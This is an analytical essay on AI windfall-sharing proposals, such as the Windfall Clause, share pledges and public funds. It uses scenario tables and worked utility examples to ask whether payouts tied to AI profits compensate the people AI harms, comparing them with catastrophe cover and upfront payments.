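# Can a share of AI's profits compensate people for AI's risks?

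## Why payouts tied to AI success may miss those AI harms

Windfall sharing is any arrangement that gives the public part of the profits of artificial intelligence (AI) firms once those profits become very large. A firm may sign a contract to donate, a government may tax, or a public fund may hold shares. Academics discussed the idea for years before companies took it up. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders agreed, and Elon Musk promised a share of stock in SpaceX, the rocket and AI company he runs, to "every kid in America", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026). In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on AI firms' equity, and President Trump has explored voluntary government stakes in the firms. Both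 approaches would let citizens share in an AI windfall, according to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*, a newsletter on AI and economics.

Some arguments for sharing AI's profits start from its benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, base everyone's claim to a share on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where a person is born, the shared stock of human knowledge and global economic justice. Another argument starts from the risks. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk if somebody built a machine far more capable than people, so they argue that fairness requires that she also receive part of the benefits "if things turn out well". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel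 of 272 experts gives some support to the premise that these risks are widely shared. They judged users, bystanders and nearly every sector of the economy vulnerable to AI risks, but placed primary responsibility for most of those risks on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies.

Payouts tied to AI success depend on things turning out well, so they may fail the people AI harms. Suppose an AI developer puts 5 percent of its shares into a public fund, and a freight broker in Izmir is one of the beneficiaries. One of the developer's systems then sets off a failure that shuts ports and payment networks across her region for two months. Her business closes, and she still owes its debts. The claims against the developer exceed everything it owns, and it goes bankrupt. The fund still holds its 5 percent, but shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy,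 after lenders, suppliers and people with claims for damages, including the broker herself. Nothing is left for the fund.

If the same system had worked, the broker would have kept her business and could also have received a payout. Anthropic may list at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, a figure that the Los Angeles Times calls uncertain. At that valuation, 5 percent of the shares would be worth $100 billion, or about $12 for each person alive if the fund divided it evenly, which nobody has promised.

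### Payment for risk and payment for harm

An outcome is one way AI development may turn out, which economists call a state of the world. An outcome-contingent payment is due only if a specified outcome occurs. Fire insurance and a share of windfall profits both work this way, but an insurer pays when things go badly, while an AI firm pays when they go extraordinarily well.

People can be compensated for danger in two ways. Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 households to a one-in-1,000 chance of a fire that would destroy a house worth $300,000. Under harm compensation, which economists call compensation ex post, the factory owner pays $300,000 to any household that loses its home, to make up the loss. Under risk compensation, or compensation ex ante, the owner pays every household $300 for being exposed to the danger, whether or not a fire follows. The expected cost is $300,000 either way.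 But if one house burns down, risk compensation gives that household only $300 toward its loss, and gives the same amount to 999 households that lost nothing.

Much of the confusion about windfall sharing comes from conflating what a payment is for with when it arrives. People exposed to a risk can receive compensation upfront, before anyone knows how the risk turns out, and the $300 could take that form. The factory owner could also promise each household $600 from next year's profits, if there are any. That money would still compensate the households for their exposure, but it would arrive later, and not at all if the factory burned down and wiped out the profits.

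Supporters of windfall sharing sometimes defend it by pointing to risk. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms bind themselves to donate a rising share of any profits above a set fraction of world output. It objects to a windfall that stays in few hands partly because "humanity at large will have borne the risk of innovations along the way". But people are exposed to that risk whether or not AI firms succeed, while the clause pays out only if a firm's profits pass the threshold.

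Arguments from benefit do not have this problem. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh limit their claim to technologies that people can expect to create enormous value, and they accept that it may not apply to advanced AI if AI falls short of that. Someone entitled to a share of the gains loses nothing further when there are no gains, but someone owed compensation for a danger is still owed it when the danger materialises, presumably even more so.

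### Five outcomes

Whether the money reaches the people who lose out depends on how AI development goes, and five outcomes show the pattern. A survivable disaster is a large AI-caused harm that leaves its victims alive but ruins the developer responsible. Catastrophe cover means insurance, bonds or funds that pay victims when a specified disaster happens.

| Outcome | Who is harmed | Windfall share | Catastrophe cover | Upfront payment |
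|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Shared success | Nobody badly, though everyone was exposed | Pays | Pays nothing, as there is no disaster | People already have it |
| B. Success in which some people lose their living | Workers whom AI replaces | Pays; reaches these workers if the distributors choose them | Pays only if its terms include loss of work | People already have it, winners and losers alike |
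| C. Limited harm, solvent developer, no windfall | Particular victims | Nothing below a profit threshold; a fund of shares keeps its ordinary value | Pays if the harm falls within its terms | People already have it, but it may be far smaller than a victim's loss |
| D. Survivable disaster | Many people, left alive but ruined | Nothing from the ruined developer | Pays up to its limit, if its funders can still pay | People have whatever they kept of it |
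| E. Extinction | Everyone | Nothing | Nothing | Of use only beforehand |

Compensation is simplest when AI succeeds and the harm everyone risked does not happen. The firm then pays everyone a share of its windfall. Because no one has a loss to make up, the payment compensates only for the risk they bore.

A windfall share works best when AI succeeds but people lose their livelihoods. The systems that replace workers also earn the profit, so the money exists when the loss occurs. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the longer report on the same proposal, opens its case with this situation, suggesting that windfall payments could act as "unemployability insurance" for someone who loses her job to rapid automation. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, the economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect lasting reductions in inequality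 from public policies that spread the returns on capital widely, such as a basic income funded by taxing capital. They limit that conclusion to "a world with human-aligned transformative AI", meaning AI that does what people want. Without such AI, there may be no such returns to spread.

Even in this outcome, payouts may not match the harm. Under the schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch, a firm owes nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output. Ten firms could each make profits of 0.09 percent of world output, or 0.9 percent in total, and displace many workers without owing anything. A payment triggered by workers' losses, regardless of developers' profits, avoids this problem. For example, OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* lists a project in which the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, is to prototype "livelihood insurance" that pays out on broad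 changes in an occupation.

The outcome closest to present conditions is limited harm without a windfall. Reti and Weil (2026) describe in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* how seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. If the families are right, the developers can pay damages out of ordinary assets, but a windfall clause would not apply, because no firm is near the threshold of 1 percent of world output. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short of the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the 2020 report that AI may cause unemployment and other turbulence without any windfall, and that the clause brings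 a benefit only where profits trigger it.

A pledge of shares works differently here, since 5 percent of a solvent firm is worth something at any level of profit. But the beneficiaries and the victims need not be the same people. Anthropic has said that its fund might send money to "specific populations", and AI companies in general have not settled who will choose the beneficiaries, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The main obstacle for victims of limited harm is proof. The effects of AI are often diffuse and hard to trace to a source, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A person who cannot show which system injured her will not collect damages, even from a rich defendant. The mismatch between beneficiaries and victims therefore remains in this outcome, but victims can still sue a developer that has money.

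### When the payer fails too

A survivable disaster that ruins the victim also ruins the firm that promised to pay her. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when the damages it owes exceed its assets and insurance. The broker in Izmir is therefore left with a worthless windfall share and a claim for damages that will bring her a fraction of what she lost, or nothing if secured lenders take the firm's remaining assets.

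If other developers survive, a rival's windfall could in principle go to victims of the failed firm's disaster, because each signatory to a windfall clause owes money on its own profits and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should receive it. This helps somewhat, but the rival would have to earn an unprecedented profit just after a severe blow to the world economy, and governments would have to let it carry on with the same kind of technology. The broker would also have to wait for the money, and she needs to pay her debts this year.

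Catastrophe cover is the only payment in the table that depends on her loss. It also draws on money from outside the developer, or money the developer has set aside beforehand. Reti and Weil argue that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks of frontier AI and that catastrophe bonds could fill the gap. Investors in these bonds put up money in advance, earn interest on it, and lose it if the named disaster happens. Liability insurance for shipping is an older model. Nearly all the world's major oil terminals require tankers to carry it before they dock, which ensures that victims of spills and collisions are properly compensated, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. But cover is available only if someone is willing to sell it, and as that title indicates, insurers are retreating from AI.

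Governments could pay the broker as a last resort, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed schemes risk "socializing losses while leaving profits privatized". She and everyone else the developer had put at risk would help fund her compensation through their taxes.

An upfront payment would have reached her whether or not the disaster came, but it would have been the same size either way. If she had received $2,000 five years earlier and spent it on her daughter's schooling, she would have been paid for the risk but would still be bankrupt.

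If a payout fails after a survivable disaster, the fault lies in its design, and a better trigger or a financially sounder payer would fix it. After extinction, no design can compensate for the harm, because there is no victim to receive money, no firm or insurer to send it and nothing to buy. Bostrom and colleagues give extra weight to compensating people for risk itself when a victim will be dead or the person responsible will lack the funds. In the discussion under *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares concluded that where everyone dies if the risk comes true, the developer has to pay the "premiums" to individuals in advance. Another commenter objected that a payment made in advance is not insurance, which is correct as a point about the word. Insurance moves money to the person who suffers the loss, whereas Soares is describing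 a payment for putting people in danger, which they can spend only in whatever time they have.

Even a survivable disaster may kill some people, and no later payment can reach them. Unlike the victims of an extinction, though, they may leave heirs who can receive one.

### Two questions

The broker's case combines two questions. The first is whether the money reaches the people who bear the loss, which depends on triggers, thresholds and who remains solvent. A windfall share does reach them when AI takes their jobs and enriches its makers, but mostly doesn't when AI does damage without enriching its makers. Better design can change that, unless nobody is left to pay.

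The other question is whether money has to be tied to the actual loss to count as compensation, and better design won't settle it. Few people would deny that a miner who draws hazard pay and is later injured was paid something for the risk, even though the money came before the injury and bore no relation to its cost. Someone could defend the broker's 5 percent fund in the same way, because in return for her exposure she held a stake that might have been worth a lot, even though it ended up paying nothing.

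The broker's ticket is only partly like the miner's hazard pay. The miner gets hazard pay for every shift, including the one when the roof falls in, while the ticket pays only if the disaster the broker is exposed to doesn't happen. If the ticket is compensation at all, whether someone in her position has reason to accept it depends on what it was worth to her beforehand and whether anyone asked her to take it.

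## What windfall-sharing proposals promise and when they pay

The girl in Azerbaijan and the broker in Izmir each bear a risk that somebody else chose to take. In two paragraphs of a paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outstrips human thinking, Bostrom and colleagues argue that the girl is owed something. They assume for the sake of analysis that superintelligence could arrive this century and would bring some risk of human extinction, a risk that would fall even on people who never agreed to the project.

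They argue that her share should be a "commensurate portion" of the benefits, and that anyone who cares about fairness should want AI to develop in a way that gives "a reasonable degree of compensation or benefit-sharing" to everybody it endangers. They ask how superintelligence should change the views a reader already holds and don't try to prove that fairness matters, so someone who gives fairness no weight has no reason to accept the conclusion. They also leave "commensurate" undefined, so readers can't tell from the argument whether the girl should get $50 or $50,000.

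They then generalise the point into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the "probabilistic harm" of exposure to someone else's risky activities. This principle is why they give extra weight to victims who will be dead or whom the person responsible cannot afford to pay.

The girl's share fits that principle badly because it arrives only if AI succeeds. If the developer ruins both her and itself, she receives nothing, even though the principle applies most strongly to people in her position.

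If AI kills everyone, nobody can be paid afterwards, so a payment that comes after the danger can only be made if people survive. It could be made larger to make up for the outcome in which it is never paid, but whether it would then compensate people for the risk is a separate moral question. This reasoning works only for extinction, because a survivable disaster would leave victims who could still be paid.

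Innovators create risks for other people, but they also bring them benefits for which nobody pays the innovators. Bostrom and colleagues warn in a footnote that charging innovators for the risks without crediting them for the benefits could produce worse incentives than doing neither.

Elsewhere, the paper gives a different reason to share the gains, one that doesn't depend on risk to life. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence or where, and most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer, so most would gain from agreeing now to an "insurance-like scheme" that redistributes part of the winnings. This would insure people against ending up poor if AI succeeds, but not against AI failing.

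The sums could be enormous. One paper calculates that 5 percent of world output would give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year if the world economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. At that level of wealth, it suggests, it hardly matters whether a very rich state gives away 0.1 percent or 10 percent, as long as it gives something. That is a good reason to agree on sharing early.

### How the Windfall Clause turns profit into a payment

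O'Keefe and colleagues propose the Windfall Clause, a contract between a firm and a distributor, the body that will receive and spend the money. Each year the firm adds up its profits before income tax, including those of its subsidiaries, and divides the total by world output. The payment works like a banded income tax, with each rate applying only to the profit inside its band.

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates, which gives these thresholds:

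| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of world output | In dollars today | Share of the slice the firm owes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | First $120 billion | 0 percent |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 percent | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20 percent |
| Above 10 percent | Above $12 trillion | 50 percent |

In one example, a firm makes a $5 trillion profit from AI in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes nothing on its first $268 billion. It owes 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of the profit. O'Keefe and colleagues, who devised the example, chose $5 trillion for ease of illustration and don't claim it is likely. Divided equally among ten billion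 people, the payment would be about $49 each for the year.

The thresholds are shares of world output because a profit that looks extraordinary today might look modest in a much larger economy. But if AI made the world rich enough to fund the $40,000 basic income with 5 percent of output, the world would produce about $6 quadrillion a year. A firm could then earn $6 trillion and still owe nothing, because its profit would only just reach 0.1 percent of that output.

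When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2020, almost no firm had reached the lowest threshold. They are inconsistent about whether any had. They place the oil company Saudi Aramco in the 1 percent band, but say on the next page that no firm is profitable enough to owe anything.

Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Saudi Aramco have all recently reported yearly pre-tax profits of more than $120 billion, so they would owe something today if they had signed the clause, though some would fall below that threshold if it counted profit after tax. A firm with profits of $160 billion would owe only $400 million, which is 1 percent of the $40 billion above the threshold and a quarter of 1 percent of its total profit. O'Keefe and colleagues set the 1 percent rate to roughly match what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, so a firm in the 1 percent band might meet its obligation by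 redirecting existing donations.

They want firms to start with these small payments so that distributors get practice while the stakes are low, and because a firm that has already paid will find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound. No company earns close to $1.2 trillion a year, the point at which payments become large.

Payments under the clause also depend on what counts as profit. A developer that spends all its revenue on training and data centres may report no profit and owe nothing, however large it has become. O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to be able to reinvest without penalty, and they leave the accounting rules for later. But they recognise that a badly designed clause could encourage firms to hold down their profits with unnecessary spending.

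### Compensation for risk is a minor motive

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the clause pays out only when there is a windfall, and they add that such cases may be a small part of the turbulence they expect from AI. They recommend other measures for the rest and are "not very confident" that firms should adopt the clause, all things considered.

They also argue that the clause could help even if no firm ever pays, because knowing about it may make people worry less about a few firms becoming immensely rich. But this reassurance applies only to futures in which there is a windfall.

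They give four main public reasons for the clause:

- supporting people who lose their work to AI
- spreading wealth that would otherwise go to a few shareholders
- keeping society stable during the change
- strengthening the norm that firms should develop AI for the common good

In their longer report on the Windfall Clause, O'Keefe and colleagues mention compensation for risk in only two places. Replying to the objection that the clause would discourage innovation, they point out that the public bears many of innovation's potential harms. They hope the clause would make a signatory carry some of those costs and "compensate their bearers", and they cite Bostrom and colleagues on this point. They also remark in the conclusion that humanity has borne the risk. In the shorter paper, they ask distributors to give particular attention to the downsides of AI, but only of "windfall-generating AI".

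The claim that the clause makes firms bear the cost of the risks they create is doubtful, because the clause's payments grow with profit rather than with danger or harm. Two firms with the same profit owe the same amount even if one was careful and the other reckless, and a firm whose product causes a disaster and destroys its own business owes nothing. Some of the money might still reach people exposed to the risk, but the clause would give firms no direct reason to reduce that exposure.

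The clause's estimated cost to a firm also shows how little the promise is worth in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. They discount future payments by 10 percent a year, as investors in such a firm might, and get an expected cost today of $649.34 million. That is about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

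Dividing $649.34 million among the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 gives each about 8 cents. O'Keefe and colleagues would object to this calculation because they think it is wrong to discount many of the clause's public benefits at an investor's rate. But even without discounting, a 1 percent chance of $49 a year is worth 49 cents a year. More signatories or better odds would raise the figure.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that firms can lawfully sign a windfall clause largely because its expected cost is low. Directors of an American company have to act in its interests, and a donation of $488 billion might look indefensible. The paper's answer is that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm makes it. It compares the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, after investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that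 year. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them, but they were reasonable pay when granted. The same reasoning makes the clause weak as payment for risk, because directors can justify a huge promise only while it will probably cost the firm nothing.

### What sets off a payment in other schemes

Other schemes use different triggers. The 2020 report describes one that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, adopted in 2019. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and profits above the caps were to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company's shares and a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

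The foundation's shares and its warrant pay in different circumstances. The shares have value as soon as investors think the company is worth something, and the foundation can get cash from them by selling them or collecting dividends. The warrant is more like the Windfall Clause because it adds nothing unless the company does extraordinarily well. It also cannot add anything before 2040.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a similar device for the clause, in which a firm would give a charity bonds that turn into shares only if the firm earns a windfall. They also like the idea of basing payments on the firm's total market value, which managers cannot easily hold down without angering shareholders. Under that version, a firm might have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

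Public funds that own AI shares resemble the foundation's stake. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss an early version, which the physicist Anthony Aguirre called a Sovereign Automation Fund. A government or non-profit would buy shares in AI companies, pay the dividends to a wide group of people, perhaps everyone in the world, and give them votes they could not sell. Anthropic's pledge of 5 percent of its shares, Senator Sanders's proposed tax on AI firms' equity and the government stakes that President Trump has explored differ in how the public would get the shares, but in each case the public's gain would depend on what the shares are worth.

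| Scheme | What has to happen before money moves | If the developer collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, 2020 schedule | Yearly profit passes 0.1 percent of world output; payments become large only above 1 percent | The firm owes nothing new; the distributor keeps what it already has |
| Windfall Clause based on market value | The firm's total value passes a set level | The firm owes nothing new |
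| OpenAI's 2019 profit cap | Investors first receive their capped returns | The non-profit gets nothing |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | The shares have value, and the foundation sells some or receives dividends | The shares are worth little or nothing |
| OpenAI Foundation's warrant | The share price rises more than tenfold, after 15 years | The warrant is worthless |
| Public fund with shares in many AI firms | The shares have value, and the fund sells some or receives dividends | The fund loses one holding and keeps the others, though their prices may fall too |

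Shares pay sooner and in more outcomes than the clause does, so they cost the firm more. O'Keefe and colleagues note that buying large stakes in AI companies would be extremely expensive and that company boards would resist. A fund that holds shares in many firms can also survive the failure of one, a protection that none of the other proposals in the table has built in. This would help the broker most, because the surviving holdings could help her after the developer has gone bankrupt.

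A national fund would probably leave out the girl in Azerbaijan. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that taxes mostly benefit citizens of the country that collects them, and that the countries hosting successful AI firms will probably be rich already. They sketch a Windfall Trust that would include her, with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and that could invest part of the money for people not yet born. (A present-day organisation has the same name.) But the trust would be funded through the Windfall Clause, so it could pay her only if a signatory earned enough profit. Aguirre's fund is the closest match to the girl's claim, because it could in principle include everyone and pay without a windfall. It would still fail her if a disaster brought down the whole industry.

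### When the firm is bankrupt or refuses to pay

If a developer goes bankrupt after causing a disaster, how much the clause can help victims depends on whether the windfall came first. The clause works year by year, so a firm that earns a windfall in 2035 and causes a disaster in 2037 would already have handed over the money for 2035. If the distributor had saved some of that money, it could send it to victims. Any amount still unpaid would be a debt, and the distributor would have to compete for it with banks, suppliers and the victims themselves. If the disaster came first, the distributor would have little or nothing to send.

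Investors may avoid firms that have promised away part of their profits, which would put signatories at a disadvantage. One solution O'Keefe and colleagues propose is for a signatory to pay in shares, then issue later investors new shares with a stronger claim on its profits than the public's. This would help the firm raise money, but it would further weaken the public's position, because those investors would be paid first when there isn't enough money for everyone.

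A solvent firm may also refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause would be legally binding. If the distributor takes on duties in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the firm's generosity, the clause is an ordinary contract. If it gives nothing in return, American courts can still enforce a promise to a charity under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, which protects people who rely on promises. However, O'Keefe and colleagues note that courts sometimes limit the remedy to what the charity lost by relying on the promise. A distributor that had spent $10 million on offices and staff could in principle recover only that $10 million, and the firm would keep the $488 billion.

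Shareholders would have trouble blocking the payments. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, they would normally have about three years from the signing to sue, and a windfall would probably still be far off when that time ran out. Courts are also reluctant to cancel the contract rights of an innocent third party, such as the distributor.

O'Keefe and colleagues also expect firms to look for ways around the clause, and they respond to three. A firm might move its profits to a related company, but the clause can count the whole group's profits. Paying the money out as dividends first would be illegal, because a firm has to allow for its debts before paying shareholders. The firm could sell its AI systems to one that never signed, but the sale price would count towards its own profit.

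The firm's power is a harder problem. A firm that earns more than 1 percent of world output would be among the most powerful organisations on earth, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with wide reach, giving distributors a stake in the firm, making the firm pay the distributors' legal fees, and letting distributors use any AI that would help the firm in court. They concede that these measures cannot prevent every abuse. The girl would have no contract with the firm, so she would depend on the distributor to sue unless the drafters gave her rights of her own.

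A voluntary payment after the event would be no safer. The proposals' own precedent is a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, but the governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect firms to become less willing to sign the clause as a windfall becomes more likely, because the promise then costs more. The firms most willing to sign may therefore be the ones least likely to owe anything.

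### Could a clause make disaster less likely?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the clause could reduce AI's risks as well as redistribute its profits. They reason that firms cut corners on safety because they want to win the race to develop transformative AI. If the winner has to give away part of its profits, firms have less to gain by winning and so less reason to cut corners.

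The starting point is a model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each firm has a capability, which measures how fast it could build transformative AI if it ignored safety. Each firm then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so more safety slows it down. The firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, and if disaster happens, every firm gets nothing.

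The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a firm minds a rival's victory. An enmity of 0.5 means a firm considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. When firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.25, it would choose 0.8, because a rival that minds losing less will sacrifice less safety to overtake.

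A Windfall Clause lowers enmity because the winner gives part of the prize to good causes that both firms value to some extent, which narrows the gap between winning and losing. Bova and colleagues examine a typical race between two firms with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. Their formulas give an average disaster risk of about 23 percent without a clause.

The effect of a clause depends on how much firms care about the causes it funds. If a dollar for good causes is worth 70 cents to a firm, a clause that takes half the prize cuts the risk to about 14 percent, and one that takes all of it cuts the risk to zero. Firms in this race are also better off pledging the whole prize than having no clause, provided a donated dollar is worth at least about 60 cents to them. Bova and colleagues also find that more dangerous races give firms more reason to sign, since everyone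 has more to gain from avoiding disaster.

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched a much weaker clause, under which a firm whose profits equal 2 percent of world output would give away about 10 percent of them. In the same race, with the same 70 cents, a pledge of 10 percent lowers the risk only from about 23 percent to about 21 percent. These figures describe an invented race and are not forecasts, but they suggest that a firm would have to pledge most of the prize to make a large difference to safety.

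Bova and colleagues also examine whether firms would still accept the clause once they knew who was ahead. Without a clause, a leader with a lead of 0.2 has an expected payoff of 0.4, on a scale where winning the whole prize safely is worth 1. If it pledges about 68 percent of the prize, again at 70 cents on the dollar, it can be completely safe, and its expected payoff rises to about 0.8. It therefore has good reason to sign even though it knows it is ahead.

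This answers the worry about firms abandoning the clause during the race, but enforcement matters most afterwards. A firm that has won safely gains more by keeping the whole prize, worth 1, than by honouring a pledge that leaves it with 0.8. If its rivals expect it to break the pledge, losing is as bad for them as it was without one, and they have the same reasons as before to cut corners. The safety benefit therefore depends on enforcement, a problem that O'Keefe and colleagues could not fully solve. Bova and colleagues recognise the difficulty and argue that firms will look for ways to make their promises credible because they have so much to gain.

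The clause in the model also takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single firm could remove the benefit by staying out. In the model, safety slows firms down but costs them no money. If safety did cost money, the clause would also discourage firms from spending on it, because a firm that keeps less of the prize has less reason to spend its own funds protecting it.

The model includes payoffs only for firms, so the girl in Azerbaijan does not appear in it. She would still be safer if the clause worked, even before anyone had won or earned a profit, and whether or not a distributor ever found her. That added safety is a better reason for someone in her position to want a clause than the payments are, at least if firms pledged far more than the 2020 schedule requires. But if the chance of disaster fell from 23 percent to 21 percent, the reduction would not compensate her for the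 21 percent risk that remained.

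## Comparing payments across good and bad outcomes

A scheme's terms show when it pays. To judge what the scheme is worth to her, the broker in Izmir also needs to know how likely each outcome is and how badly off she would be in it. Economists combine the two using an Arrow security, a claim that pays one dollar if a named outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. It is named after Kenneth Arrow, who showed in the 1950s how trade in such claims could spread risk.

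If a disaster has a 10 percent chance, a claim that pays $1 in a disaster costs its seller 10 cents on average, so 10 cents is a fair price. Any promise about how AI turns out is a bundle of such claims. A windfall share for everyone bundles claims on the outcomes in which AI succeeds, catastrophe cover bundles claims on disaster, and an upfront payment is an equal number of claims on every outcome. If people could buy all these claims at fair prices, they would move money from the outcomes in which they are rich to those in which they are poor. But Dionne and Harrington (1992), introducing a collection of papers on insurance, point out that no market shifts risk completely. Nobody sells a standard claim on most of the outcomes that matter here.

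For the same expected cost, a payment is worth most in the outcome where the recipient is poorest. The probability of the outcome doesn't affect the comparison, because a less likely outcome allows a proportionally larger payment. One dollar of expected cost funds a payment of $10 in an outcome with a 10 percent chance, or $1.67 in an outcome with a 60 percent chance. The comparison therefore depends on how much the recipient needs the money, and an extra $1,000 does more for someone living on $40,000 than for someone living on $120,000.

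### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the broker's income is in thousands of dollars a year. The example leaves out limited harm because a solvent developer can pay damages for it.

| Outcome | Probability | Her income |
|---|---|---|
| Shared success | 0.60 | 120 |
| Success in which AI takes her job | 0.25 | 40 |
| Survivable disaster | 0.10 | 40 |
| Extinction | 0.05 | None |

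Suppose four schemes each have an expected cost of 5 per person, far more than any firm has promised. A universal windfall share pays out in both kinds of success, which have a combined probability of 0.85, so it can pay 5 ÷ 0.85, or about 5.88. A windfall share limited to displaced workers can pay 20. Catastrophe cover can pay 50 because disaster has a probability of 0.10. An upfront payment is 5 in every outcome.

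The example compares payments using logarithmic utility, a standard assumption that each percentage rise in income is worth the same to a person whatever her starting income. Going from 40 to 60 is worth as much as going from 120 to 180. The gain from a payment is the probability of the outcome multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of her new income to her old income. For the displaced workers' share, that is 0.25 × ln(60 ÷ 40), or 0.101. The sum covers only the outcomes she survives. The last column converts each gain into a pay rise that she would value equally and that is the same in every outcome she survives.

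| Scheme | Payment | Gain | Equivalent pay rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal windfall share | 5.88 in either success | 0.063 | 6.9 percent |
| Upfront payment | 5 in every outcome | 0.066 | 7.2 percent |
| Catastrophe cover | 50 in the disaster | 0.081 | 8.9 percent |
| Windfall share for displaced workers | 20 if AI takes her job | 0.101 | 11.3 percent |

The universal share comes last because about 70 percent of its budget goes to payments in shared success, when she already has 120. That money produces less than half of the scheme's benefit. The rest comes from the small part of the budget that reaches her after she loses her job.

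Catastrophe cover pays only when she is poor, but it still produces a smaller gain than the displaced workers' share. Her income is 40 whether she suffers a disaster or loses her job. Cover pays all its money in one large, rare payment, so the last few thousand dollars help her less because she already has nearly 90. The best use of the budget is to pay her 14.29 in either case, which gives a gain of 0.107.

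Real cover would also cost more than its expected payout, because its providers want a return for taking the risk. She would do better with the upfront payment if cover cost more than about 1.35 times its expected payout, and even with the universal share if it cost more than about 1.42 times. What investors and insurers charge therefore matters as much as how much she needs the money in each outcome.

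A payment limited to displaced workers requires somebody to decide who counts as displaced, and some people may be missed. If the unclaimed money benefited nobody, a targeted payment of 20 would still do better than the universal one as long as it reached at least 62 percent of the people AI had put out of work. That may be hard to achieve across borders. Poor countries have industrialised by offering cheap labour, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automation could close that route. If a garment factory never opens because of AI, a distributor looking for dismissed workers would not find the people it would have employed.

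### When the odds change

The ranking depends on the invented probabilities and incomes. Each row of the table below changes one of them and adjusts the chance of shared success to keep the probabilities summing to 1. Every scheme still has an expected cost of 5, so the payments change with the probabilities.

| Change | Universal share | Displaced workers' share | Catastrophe cover | Upfront payment |
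|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.066 |
| Chance of disaster rises to 0.20 | 0.066 | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.073 |
| Chance of losing her job falls to 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Her income in a disaster is 10 | 0.063 | 0.101 | 0.179 | 0.094 |
| Chance of extinction rises to 0.15 | 0.066 | 0.101 | 0.081 | 0.062 |

Doubling the chance of disaster brings catastrophe cover almost level with the displaced workers' share. The two tie when disaster and job loss are equally likely, as in the third row, where each has a probability of 0.10. So the displaced workers' share does better than cover in the original example only because the broker is more likely to lose her job to a successful AI than to suffer a disaster. Someone who thinks disaster is the more likely of the two should prefer cover.

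The fourth row matters most for the broker as first described, with a closed business and debts. If a disaster leaves her with 10 instead of 40, catastrophe cover is worth nearly three times as much as the universal share. Cover becomes worth more than the displaced workers' share once her income in a disaster falls below about 28. The upfront payment also becomes worth more, because it gives her 5 when she has only 10. The value of both windfall shares stays the same.

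Raising the chance of extinction makes the upfront payment look worse than the universal share because the model gives no value to money she receives in an outcome she doesn't survive, even if she could spend it beforehand. The model also omits the harm to her from the risk of death itself, which money paid to survivors may be unable to offset.

### The payout shrinks as the danger grows

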